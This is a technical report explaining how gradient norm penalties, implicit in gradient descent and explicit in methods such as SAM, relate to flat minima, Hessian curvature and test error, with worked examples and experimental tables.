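# Gradient norm penalties as flatness regularisers, and what they imply for Hessian eigenvalues and generalisation error

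## Loss gradients, curvature and the idea of a flat minimum

A gradient norm penalty is a term added to the loss, the measure of error that a neural network is trained to minimise. The penalty grows with the length of the loss gradient, the vector that records how steeply the loss changes as the network's weights change. It is meant to lead training to a "flat" minimum, a setting of the weights around which the loss rises only slowly. Many researchers expect flat minima to give lower error on data not used in training. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which means changing training to improve performance on new data rather than to fit the training data more closely.

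### What training minimises

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written below as one long vector w. For each training example, such as an image and its correct label, a loss function measures how bad the network's prediction is. The training loss is the average loss over the training set. The population loss, also called the generalisation error, is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, which is what a user of the network cares about. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. Experimenters can't compute the population loss exactly, so they estimate it on a held-out test set. They usually report test error, the share of test examples that the network gets wrong.

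The standard way to lower the training loss L is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the algorithm steps the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses the average gradient over a small random sample, called a mini-batch. This average is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and the method that uses it is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

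Large networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly at many different settings of the weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, point out that such minima can have similar training loss but very different population loss. We then can't use training loss alone to distinguish good minima from bad ones, so we need another property, and flatness is one candidate.

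### An example with two weights

Take a loss with just two weights, x and y:

L(x, y) = ½(10x² + y²)

Its gradient is (10x, y), which is zero only at the minimum (0, 0). Moving 0.1 from the minimum along x gives a gradient of length 1 and a loss of 0.05. The same move along y gives a gradient of length 0.1 and a loss of 0.005. The gradient grows ten times faster along x than along y.

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this difference in curvature. Here it is diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If multiplying a vector by H only scales it by a factor λ, that vector is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue, the curvature of the loss in that direction. The example has eigenvalues 10 (along x) and 1 (along y), so the largest eigenvalue, λmax, is 10, and the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is 11.

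Real losses are not quadratic, but close to a minimum w\* they usually look it. For a small displacement ε,

L(w\* + ε) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ εᵀHε  and  ∇L(w\* + ε) ≈ Hε

Both relations hold exactly in the example, but in a network they hold only in some neighbourhood of the minimum, whose size matters in practice.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. Each step of gradient descent on the example multiplies x by 1 − 10η and y by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, x reaches zero in one step while y keeps 90% of its value. With η above 0.2, x overshoots zero by more each step and diverges. In general, gradient descent on the quadratic approximation is unstable at a minimum exactly when λmax exceeds 2/η, a rule Kamber and Parhi (2025) use in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*. A large learning rate therefore rules out the most sharply curved minima even without a gradient norm penalty.

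For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has 10¹² entries, too many to compute in full in practice. But software can compute a Hessian-vector product, the Hessian times a chosen vector, with little computation and without forming the matrix. In the example, the product of H with (1, 0) is (10, 0).

### The flat-minimum hypothesis

The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays nearly constant. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber based their argument on the minimum description length principle, which holds that a model that can be described in fewer bits tends to generalise better. Weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than those at a sharp one, so they take fewer bits to describe.

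To make the count explicit, they drew a box in weight space around a solution, within which the network's outputs barely change. One can specify a weight by repeatedly halving an interval of possible values, recording one bit each time, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. Halving the tolerance therefore adds one bit. In the two-weight example, if a rise of 0.05 in the loss is acceptable (using the loss in place of the outputs for simplicity), x alone may be off by 0.1 or y alone by about 0.32, so x needs about 1.7 more bits than y. Summed over many weights, such differences distinguish a simple network from a complicated one.

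The argument is suggestive rather than conclusive. The description-length principle is a general preference for simplicity, and the derivation in an earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, also assumes that the complete data can be modelled without exact values for all the weights. The experiments were small. In one, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained networks with twenty hidden units on 200 noisy points, where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained with their flat-minimum algorithm ended at most 0.25 above it. But the algorithm also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from flatness and how much from the smaller network.

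In a second intuition, now more common, the loss on unseen data is a randomly perturbed version of the training loss. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a study of a recent optimiser, describes it this way. Suppose the perturbation only shifts the valley slightly. The loss of a network at the bottom of the training valley then rises more if the valley is sharp. In the example, a shift of 0.1 along x raises the loss ten times as much as the same shift along y.

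### Large batches and sharp minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), made the hypothesis prominent again. Practitioners wanted large batches so that many processors could share the work of each step, but they had noticed that the resulting networks did worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of 10% of the training set, continuing until the loss stopped improving. With both batch sizes, the networks fitted the training data almost completely.

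One way to measure sharpness is to search a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. Each weight can move by up to 0.001 times one plus its absolute value, and the score is the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
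| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (images) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (images) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

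In all six cases the large-batch minimum was sharper and the test accuracy lower, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than a hundredfold and accuracy fell by 0.22 percentage points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by more than three points.

Keskar and colleagues thought noise was the cause. Small batches give noisy gradients, and noise can knock the weights out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one. As evidence, they started large-batch training from weights produced by small-batch training. After enough small-batch epochs (passes through the data), the large-batch runs also reached flat minima and good accuracy. Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. When they enlarged the training set with rotated, shifted and mirrored images,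 large-batch networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of small-batch ones, beating them in two of four cases. Yet the large-batch networks' sharpness scores stayed between 104 and 469, so their minima were still not flat by the standard of the earlier small-batch runs.

Later work also weakened the link to batch size. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) studied the same gap, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments that traced the gap to large-batch training making fewer weight updates, and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. The survey also cites training on ImageNet, a large image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy. The original large-batch result is therefore a correlation with at least one other explanation, though this does not refute the flat-minimum hypothesis.

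Keskar and colleagues considered reducing sharpness directly by minimising the highest loss in a neighbourhood instead of the loss at a point, but judged that this would take too much computation. Foret and colleagues' sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates this approach with less computation.

### Several measures of flatness

The word "flat" has never had one agreed definition. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had in mind the size of a region. Most later work uses one of the following measures, each smaller at a flatter minimum:

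- the largest Hessian eigenvalue λmax, the curvature in the single steepest direction;
- the Hessian trace, which sets the average rise in loss under small random changes to the weights;
- the worst-case loss increase, the largest rise in training loss anywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

In the two-weight example, the worst move of length ρ is along x and raises the loss by 5ρ², which is ½λmaxρ². A move of the same length in a random direction raises it by 2.75ρ² on average, which is the trace times ρ² divided by twice the number of weights. A second minimum with Hessian diag(6, 6) is flatter than the first by largest eigenvalue (6 against 10) but slightly sharper by trace (12 against 11).

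The conflict also arises outside made-up Hessians. Kamber and Parhi study how to write a given matrix as a product of others, which behaves like a network without nonlinear units. For the matrix diag(11, 2, 1), they give the factorisation into diag(√11, 2/3, 1) and diag(√11, 3, 1), whose λmax is 44, the lowest possible for any exact factorisation. The even split, into two copies of diag(√11, √2, 1), has the same λmax, so a method that uses only λmax cannot distinguish the two, although the trace is 168 for the even split and about 201 for the uneven one.

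The choice of measure can also change where training ends up. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, proved that for small ρ, minimising the worst-case loss favours minima with the smallest λmax, while minimising the average loss over random directions favours those with the smallest trace. They also built a four-weight loss with a surface of equally good minima. On this surface, full-batch SAM drifted to where λmax was smallest, and SAM with one example per batch drifted to where the trace was smallest.

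Even the worst-case loss increase within a ball of radius ρ corresponds to λmax only while ρ is small. A wider ball can include a steep wall or other minima. In *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) regard this as common in practice.

Researchers disagree about which measure of sharpness to use. Zhang and colleagues treat λmax as a proper measure, while *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) uses the trace because λmax has shown only limited correlation with generalisation. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions, and λmax describes just one direction among those, which is a geometric reason to expect the correlation to be limited. Researchers also dispute whether any of these measures reliably tracks test error,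 since *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions.

### Gradients with respect to weights, and the puzzle they pose

"Gradient regularisation" is also the name of an older technique that penalises derivatives with respect to the inputs, such as the pixels of an image, so that a small change to the input cannot change the prediction much. The penalties in this report use derivatives with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the older technique to the "double backpropagation" of Drucker and Le Cun in the early 1990s, and *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) uses the shared name in its title. Zhao,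 Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, warn against confusing the two techniques.

Their penalty is the simplest of its kind. In place of L(w), training minimises

L(w) + c‖∇L(w)‖

where ‖∇L(w)‖ is the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues argue that the gradient norm bounds how fast the loss can change nearby, so that lowering it should lead to flatter minima.

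A gradient norm penalty cannot distinguish a sharp minimum from a flat one at the minimum itself, because the gradient is zero at every smooth minimum. For example, the sharp valley ½(10x² + y²) and the rounder valley ½(x² + y²) both have zero penalty at the bottom, whatever the value of c.

The loss gradient is zero at every minimum, so a penalty on its norm is the same at flat and sharp minima. It is not obvious how such a term could select the flat ones. Any preference for them would have to come from the surrounding points, where the gradient depends on curvature. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not face this problem, because they penalised derivatives of the network's outputs, which need not vanish when the network fits its data.

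## The gradient norm penalty implicit in gradient descent (2020–2022)

A gradient norm penalty is zero at every minimum, so if it favours flat minima, it must do so during the descent. Plain gradient descent already contains such a penalty implicitly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found it by comparing the steps of gradient descent with the smooth path those steps approximate.

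### From a finite step to a modified loss

With an infinitely small learning rate, the weights would follow a continuous curve, called gradient flow, that heads straight downhill at every moment:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Gradient descent keeps the same direction throughout each finite step, while the gradient flow of L turns continuously as the gradient changes, so the two drift apart. Backward error analysis describes this drift by looking for a slightly different loss whose flow passes through the steps. *Rod Flow* (2026) traces the idea to James Wilkinson's work on numerical linear algebra in the 1960s.

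*Learning the identity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write g for the gradient and H for the Hessian at the current weights. After time η, gradient flow reaches

w − ηg + (η²/2)Hg + terms of order η³

The term with Hg appears because the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent stops at w − ηg, so the new loss has to cancel that term. Flow on L + ηR, for some function R still to be found, adds −η²∇R to the expression above, and the cancellation works if ∇R = ½Hg. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg, R must be ¼‖∇L‖². The modified loss is therefore

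L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

One step of gradient descent matches the gradient flow of this loss with an error of order η³, compared with η² for the gradient flow of L itself. The penalty in this loss differs from Zhao and colleagues' because the norm is squared and the learning rate fixes the coefficient.

The quadratic loss ½(10x² + y²) provides a check on the modified loss. With η = 0.01, each gradient descent step multiplies x by 0.9. Gradient flow on the original loss shrinks x at a rate of 10, which multiplies it by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 over the same time. Matching 0.9 exactly would require a rate of −ln(0.9)/0.01 ≈ 10.54. The modified loss along x is 5x² + (0.01/4)(10x)² = 5.25x², which gives a rate of 10.5. Along y, where the curvature is 1, the rate changes only from 1 to 1.005.

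### How the penalty can select a flat minimum

The quadratic has a single minimum, so there the penalty can change only the speed of descent. Barrett and Dherin also studied a loss with a whole curve of minima:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 0.6)²

Any two weights whose product is 0.6 fit the data perfectly. The squared gradient norm is (a² + b²)(ab − 0.6)², which equals 2(a² + b²)L. At a minimum, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, is also a² + b², so near the curve of minima the squared gradient norm is about twice the loss times λmax. At equal loss, the penalty is smaller near flatter minima, so it pushes the weights sideways along the valley as they descend, until they reach the bottom.

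In this example the effect is small. Starting from a = 2.8, b = 3.5, gradient flow ends at a minimum with λmax of about 4.57, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.025 ends at one with λmax of about 4.18. The flattest minimum, where a = b, has λmax = 1.2. A much larger learning rate would make the steps unstable. Barrett and Dherin instead added the penalty explicitly, with a large coefficient and a tiny learning rate, which brought the weights to the flattest part of the curve.

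### Barrett and Dherin's experiments on networks

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared the networks that fitted the training data exactly, each at the point in training when its test accuracy was highest. Networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. To examine the region around each solution, they multiplied every weight by random noise and measured the gradient norm again. The networks trained with large learning rates still had smaller gradients, and they lost less accuracy under the noise. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, showed the same relation between learning rate, gradient norm and test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

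These results fit the theory, but a large learning rate also excludes sharp minima directly, because gradient descent is unstable where λmax exceeds 2/η. Flatness here means a low gradient norm near the solution, not a measured λmax or Hessian trace. Barrett and Dherin also found smaller gradients in larger networks, but they averaged the squared gradient over the weights. The number of weights cancels in the modified loss, so the formula alone gives no reason to expect more regularisation in a larger network.

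Adding an explicit penalty to the loss separates its effect from that of the learning rate. Barrett and Dherin did this with ResNet-18 in what they describe as an initial demonstration, and CIFAR-10 test accuracy rose by more than 12%. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) later tested the formula by estimating the penalty's coefficient from the gap between training steps and gradient flow. Their estimate matched the value that Barrett and Dherin had derived. This supports the description of the path that gradient descent takes, but it does not show how much the penalty contributes to test accuracy.

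### Mini-batches add a variance term

Most networks train on mini-batches, which changes the derivation. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) worked out the case in which every example appears once per epoch, in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Suppose there are m mini-batches, and batch k has loss L_k, gradient g_k and Hessian H_k. Before batch j, each earlier batch k has moved the weights by about −ηg_k. This changes the gradient of batch j by about −ηH_j g_k, and so adds about η²H_j g_k to batch j's update.

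Which of these terms occur depends on the order of the batches. But every order has a reverse, so on average over all orders each pair of different batches contributes half its term. Flow on L over the same time would also contain the pairs in which j and k are the same batch. SGD lacks those terms, H_k g_k, and each is half the gradient of ‖g_k‖². To account for their absence, the modified loss needs a penalty on every mini-batch gradient separately:

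L(w) + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇L_k(w)‖²

The mean squared norm of the mini-batch gradients is larger than the squared norm of their mean. The difference is the variance of the gradients between batches:

(1/m) Σ ‖∇L_k‖² = ‖∇L‖² + (1/m) Σ ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖²

With one weight and two batches whose gradients are 3 and −1, the full gradient is 1, and the mean squared gradient is 5, which is the square of the full gradient (1) plus the variance (4). If the gradients are 2 and −2, the weight is at a stationary point of the training loss, but the mean square is still 4. The mini-batch penalty can therefore distinguish between minima, whereas the full-batch penalty is zero at all of them. The mini-batch penalty is zero only where every batch's gradient is zero, as happens when a network fits each example perfectly.

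For a large training set, the variance part of the penalty is proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. This would explain practitioners' existing rule of scaling the learning rate with the batch size. Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found similar test accuracy at different batch sizes when they held η/B constant, as long as the batches were not too large.

They also added the penalty explicitly while training at a small learning rate of 2⁻⁹. This raised test accuracy, most of all when the coefficient that replaces η in the penalty was 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate without the penalty. The learning rate that gave the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the highest training accuracy without the explicit penalty, but the two were equal with it. The explicit penalty therefore provided much of the benefit of a large learning rate.

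Another experiment by Smith and colleagues bears on the older explanation that gradient noise knocks the weights out of narrow valleys. They took n small steps on each mini-batch before moving to the next. For the same total step per batch, this divides the implicit penalty by n but leaves the noise unchanged to leading order. On a larger Wide-ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with sixteen, although the sixteen-step runs made 16 times as many updates. If noise alone were responsible for the better generalisation, the two accuracies should have been about equal.

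### Full-batch training with an explicit penalty

If small batches help through this penalty, adding it to full-batch training should recover their accuracy. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). They calculated the penalty over fixed blocks of 128 images, which gave them its mini-batch form without random sampling. Each full-batch row of the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

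| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times longer, new learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty over blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, here 0.25. Longer training and clipping had closed about 18 points of the 20-point gap between full-batch and mini-batch training before the penalty was added. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty gave 93.75% accuracy, so the penalty added about 1.8 points at that learning rate. Barrett and Dherin reported a far larger gain of 12%, but their baseline was much less well tuned. Because Geiping and colleagues added the penalty after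 clipping, we can't tell how much it would have helped without clipping.

As a control, they added the same penalty to ordinary mini-batch training. Accuracy rose from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs, as expected if SGD already has the penalty implicitly. They also removed the remaining randomness by replacing random changes to the images with a fixed training set ten times the size. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD.

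So good test accuracy does not require noise in this setting. The evidence on curvature is weaker. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and saw a wider valley after clipping and regularisation, but clipping contributed to the widening. The loss along a random direction also mostly reflects the average curvature, which the Hessian trace measures.

### Which gradient norm matters

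Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*. They trained ResNet-18 with batches of 5,120 images and divided each batch into "micro-batches" of 128, the size of the small batches they wanted to imitate. They tried several penalties, averaging each over the micro-batches and tuning the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method.

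One of the four penalties was the squared gradient norm. Another, the Fisher trace penalty, is the same except that the labels come from the network's predicted probabilities instead of the data. The other two used the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. One weighted the output classes equally and the other randomly.

| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
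|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Large batches | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Large, gradient norm | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| Large, Fisher trace | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| Large, Jacobian (equal weights) | 90.41 | 65.95 | 22.86 | 91.76 |
| Large, Jacobian (random weights) | 90.46 | 66.41 | 26.07 | 92.08 |

On CIFAR-100, the gradient norm penalty recovered 3.8 of the 4.6 points lost to large batches, and the Fisher trace penalty recovered all 4.6. The Jacobian penalties failed there and worsened results on Tiny-ImageNet. A loss gradient is the Jacobian multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, so it gives most weight to the examples and classes that the network still gets wrong. Novack and colleagues suggest that this weighting may be essential.

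The size of the micro-batch mattered as much as the choice of derivative. With micro-batches of 2,560, half the full batch, the gradient norm penalty gave 64.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, lower than large-batch training with no penalty. On Tiny-ImageNet the penalty still helped, but accuracy reached only 32.0%, compared with 37.8% for micro-batches of 128. Large micro-batches average out most of the variance between gradients, so the penalised norm is close to the full-batch norm.

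This suggests that most of the benefit of small batches comes from the variance term, rather than from the steepness of the full training loss that Barrett and Dherin analysed. Flatness could still explain this benefit. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) note that low gradient variance is also linked to flatness, and that earlier work found that it predicts generalisation.

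Large-batch training can also recover the accuracy without a penalty. Novack and colleagues rescaled each large-batch gradient to the length of a micro-batch gradient and reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, close to small-batch training, although the micro-batch gradient norms during training did not resemble those of small batches. On CIFAR-100 the same method reached only 68.4%. They concluded that a result on CIFAR-10 alone is weak support for a theory of generalisation, and named the papers by Barrett and Dherin, Smith and colleagues, and Geiping and colleagues among those that rely on such evidence.

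### Where the analysis stops working

Backward error analysis assumes small steps. On a quadratic with curvature λ, the exact rate of descent is

−ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

and the gradient norm penalty supplies only the term ηλ²/2. For curvature 10 and η = 0.05, the exact rate is 13.9 and the modified loss gives 12.5. No finite rate can match the single step to the minimum at η = 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.2 it still converges, but x changes sign at every step, and a flow along x can never cross the minimum. The description thus breaks down at half the learning rate at which training becomes unstable. Full-batch training often runs close to instability, at the "edge of stability", for which *Rod Flow* offers a different continuous model.

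The requirement is stricter for SGD, because the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch must be small. In Smith and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a best learning rate of 2⁻⁶, that product is about 24. They call the assumption "an extreme approximation". The theorem therefore does not guarantee the close match they found in the experiment between the best penalty and the best learning rate.

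The derivation also needs a smooth loss, since it uses the Hessian and assumes it changes little. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so their losses have kinks. Even where the analysis holds, the full-batch penalty can't move weights out of a sharp minimum. Barrett and Dherin proved that, for a non-negative loss, every local minimum of the original loss is still a local minimum of the modified one.

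### A different norm for Adam

The implicit penalty depends on the optimiser. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, strengthens the penalty on the squared gradient norm. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2024) quotes a formula by which the penalty is 19 times as strong at β = 0.9 as in plain gradient descent with the same effective learning rate.

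Their own subject was Adam, a standard optimiser for language models. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Two numbers, β₁ and β₂, set how long these averages remember old values, with common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. For full-batch Adam, during most of training, the modified loss is approximately

L(w) + (η/2)[(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] ‖∇L(w)‖₁

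Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the one-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. With the default settings the bracket is 19 − 1,999, so the coefficient is −990η, and the negative sign means the term favours large gradients. This happens because Adam averages the squared gradients over more past steps than the gradients themselves. When gradients are shrinking, old large values keep the denominator high and shorten the step, so Adam moves more slowly towards regions with small gradients.

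In tests with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, raising β₂ increased the one-norm and lowered test accuracy, while raising β₁ did the opposite. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains reports that Adam finds sharper minima than SGD, though they note that Adam often generalises better than SGD on transformers.

Cattaneo and Shigida calculated that, because of mini-batch noise, a larger β₂ counteracts the reward for large gradients when batches are small and strengthens it when they are large. The effect reverses at a batch size of about twice the ratio of the gradient variance between examples to the squared norm of the full gradient. In a small transformer that they trained until it overfitted, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation result at small batch sizes and worsened it at large ones. The effect of β₂ on sharpness also reversed with batch size in a language model with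 280 million weights.

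## Penalising the gradient norm at each training step (2021–2023)

In ordinary training, the learning rate and batch size fix the strength of the implicit penalty. The strength of an explicit penalty can be set separately, but the penalty's gradient contains the Hessian, which is too large to compute. Two methods avoid computing the Hessian by evaluating a second ordinary gradient a short distance uphill, although the earlier one, SAM, was not originally derived from the gradient norm.

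### SAM and the worst-case loss

Foret and colleagues designed SAM to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has low training loss. Instead of L(w), SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ:

max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

This is the training loss at w plus the worst-case loss increase, R0. Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM treats the loss as linear within the ball. A linear function rises fastest along its gradient. Write g₁ for the gradient at w and u = g₁/‖g₁‖ for the uphill direction. The estimated worst point is then w + ρu. SAM computes the gradient g₂ at that point and applies it to the original weights:

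w ← w − ηg₂, where g₂ = ∇L(w + ρu)

Each update takes two gradient evaluations, about twice the computation of an SGD step.

On the loss ½(10x² + y²), the gradient at (0.1, 0.1) is (1, 0.1). With ρ = 0.05, SAM moves uphill to about (0.150, 0.105) and uses the gradient there, which is about (1.50, 0.105). This lengthens the step by 50% along x, where the curvature is 10, and by 5% along y, where it is 1.

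Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs on CIFAR, to allow for SAM's extra computation, and reported the better result. They chose ρ using a tenth of the training set. On CIFAR-100, SAM lowered the test error of a WideResNet-28-10 from 18.8% to 16.5%. On ImageNet, the advantage depended on the length of training. ResNet-50 reached 22.5% error after 100 epochs with SAM and 22.3% after 200 ordinary epochs, which take about the same computation. With twice that computation, SAM reached 21.4% while ordinary training stayed at 22.3%.

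The gains were much larger when some training labels were wrong. After Foret and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, SAM reached 93.4% accuracy on the clean test set, against 68.8% for SGD, even though they had tuned ρ on correctly labelled images.

SAM's success does not seem to depend on solving its stated problem accurately. Taking five uphill steps instead of one found much higher losses nearby. On CIFAR-10, the estimated sharpness at the end of training was 2.26 with five steps and 0.17 with one, but the test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, the extra steps improved the test error by only about 0.1 points.

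The SAM update also leaves out a term that arises because the uphill point moves when w changes. This term is of order ρ²/‖g₁‖, which is small early in training and can grow as the gradient shrinks. In a test on CIFAR-10, the updates with and without the term pointed in nearly the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near convergence. Leaving the term out gave lower test error, for reasons that Foret and colleagues call "quite unclear".

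*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) gives a geometric reason why a gradient computed at one point should help when applied at another. At a large enough distance, the highest loss lies towards the sharply curved directions, and g₂ tilts further that way than g₁ does, as in the example. The paper proves that a long enough move along g₂ raises the loss more than an equally long move along g₁, provided the loss curves upwards in every direction and the two gradients are not parallel. Subtracting g₂ therefore moves the weights more directly away from the nearby region of highest loss.

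### From SAM to an explicit penalty

Expanding the loss at SAM's uphill point gives

L(w + ρu) = L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + ½ρ²uᵀHu + …

To first order in ρ, SAM therefore minimises the training loss plus ρ times the gradient norm. In the example above, the loss is 0.055, the gradient norm term is 0.050 and the curvature term is 0.012. But close enough to a minimum, the curvature term is larger than the gradient norm term.

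One comparison by Foret and colleagues suggests that the gradient norm term matters. Moving the weights a fixed distance in a random direction, which cancels this term on average, gave lower test accuracy than moving them uphill.

Zhao and colleagues started from the penalty itself, L(w) + c‖∇L(w)‖. A small change δ in the weights changes the gradient by Hδ. Only the part of that change along u alters the gradient's length to first order, so the length changes by uᵀHδ. The gradient of ‖∇L‖ is therefore Hu, and the gradient of the penalised loss is

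g₁ + cHu

Hu is a Hessian-vector product, and a finite difference can approximate it. If we move a distance r uphill and compute g₂ there, the gradient has changed by about rHu, so

Hu ≈ (g₂ − g₁)/r

Substituting this gives g₁ + (c/r)(g₂ − g₁). With α = c/r, each training step is as follows:

1. Compute g₁ on a mini-batch at the current weights w.
2. Move to w + rg₁/‖g₁‖.
3. Compute g₂ there on the same mini-batch.
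4. Return to w and update it: w ← w − η[(1 − α)g₁ + αg₂].

Setting α = 0 gives SGD, and α = 1 gives SAM with radius r, so in SAM the penalty's strength c equals the length of the uphill step. Zhao and colleagues separate the two because c sets how much the gradient norm counts, while r controls the accuracy of the approximation. A large r makes the finite difference inaccurate if the curvature changes along the step, and a very small r loses numerical precision because the two gradients being subtracted are nearly equal.

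Each step penalises the mini-batch gradient norm, which includes the variance between batches. For SAM, Foret and colleagues computed the uphill step separately on subsets of m examples, and smaller subsets tended to give better test results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Novack and colleagues similarly found that a gradient norm penalty works best when computed over small micro-batches.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, regard the gradient norm term as a fault in SAM. They argue that flatness at a minimum depends on second derivatives, and that the gradient norm hides the curvature term for most of training. Their method sets the uphill distance to σ/‖g₁‖ for a fixed σ, so that the first-order rise in loss is always σ.

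But the gradient norm term already brings curvature into the update, because its gradient is Hu. Their method still adds Hu, multiplied by σ/‖g₁‖. If the method treats the uphill move as fixed when differentiating, as SAM does, the added term is to leading order the gradient of σ log‖∇L‖. The method would then penalise the logarithm of the gradient norm, with an effect that strengthens as the gradient shrinks.

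### Test error with the explicit penalty

Zhao and colleagues tuned each network on CIFAR in three stages. They first took the learning rate and similar settings from ordinary training. They then set α = 1 and chose r from five values. Finally, they kept that r and tried α from 0.1 to 0.9. On ImageNet they fixed r at 0.05 and tried only 0.7 and 0.8 for α.

| Test error (%) | Standard | SAM | Penalty |
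|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2.81 | 2.43 | 2.16 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 16.92 | 14.87 | 14.28 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 26.98 | 27.13 | 27.07 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S16), CIFAR-10 | 13.31 | 12.63 | 12.29 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64 | 23.16 | 22.87 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97 | 21.02 | 20.53 |

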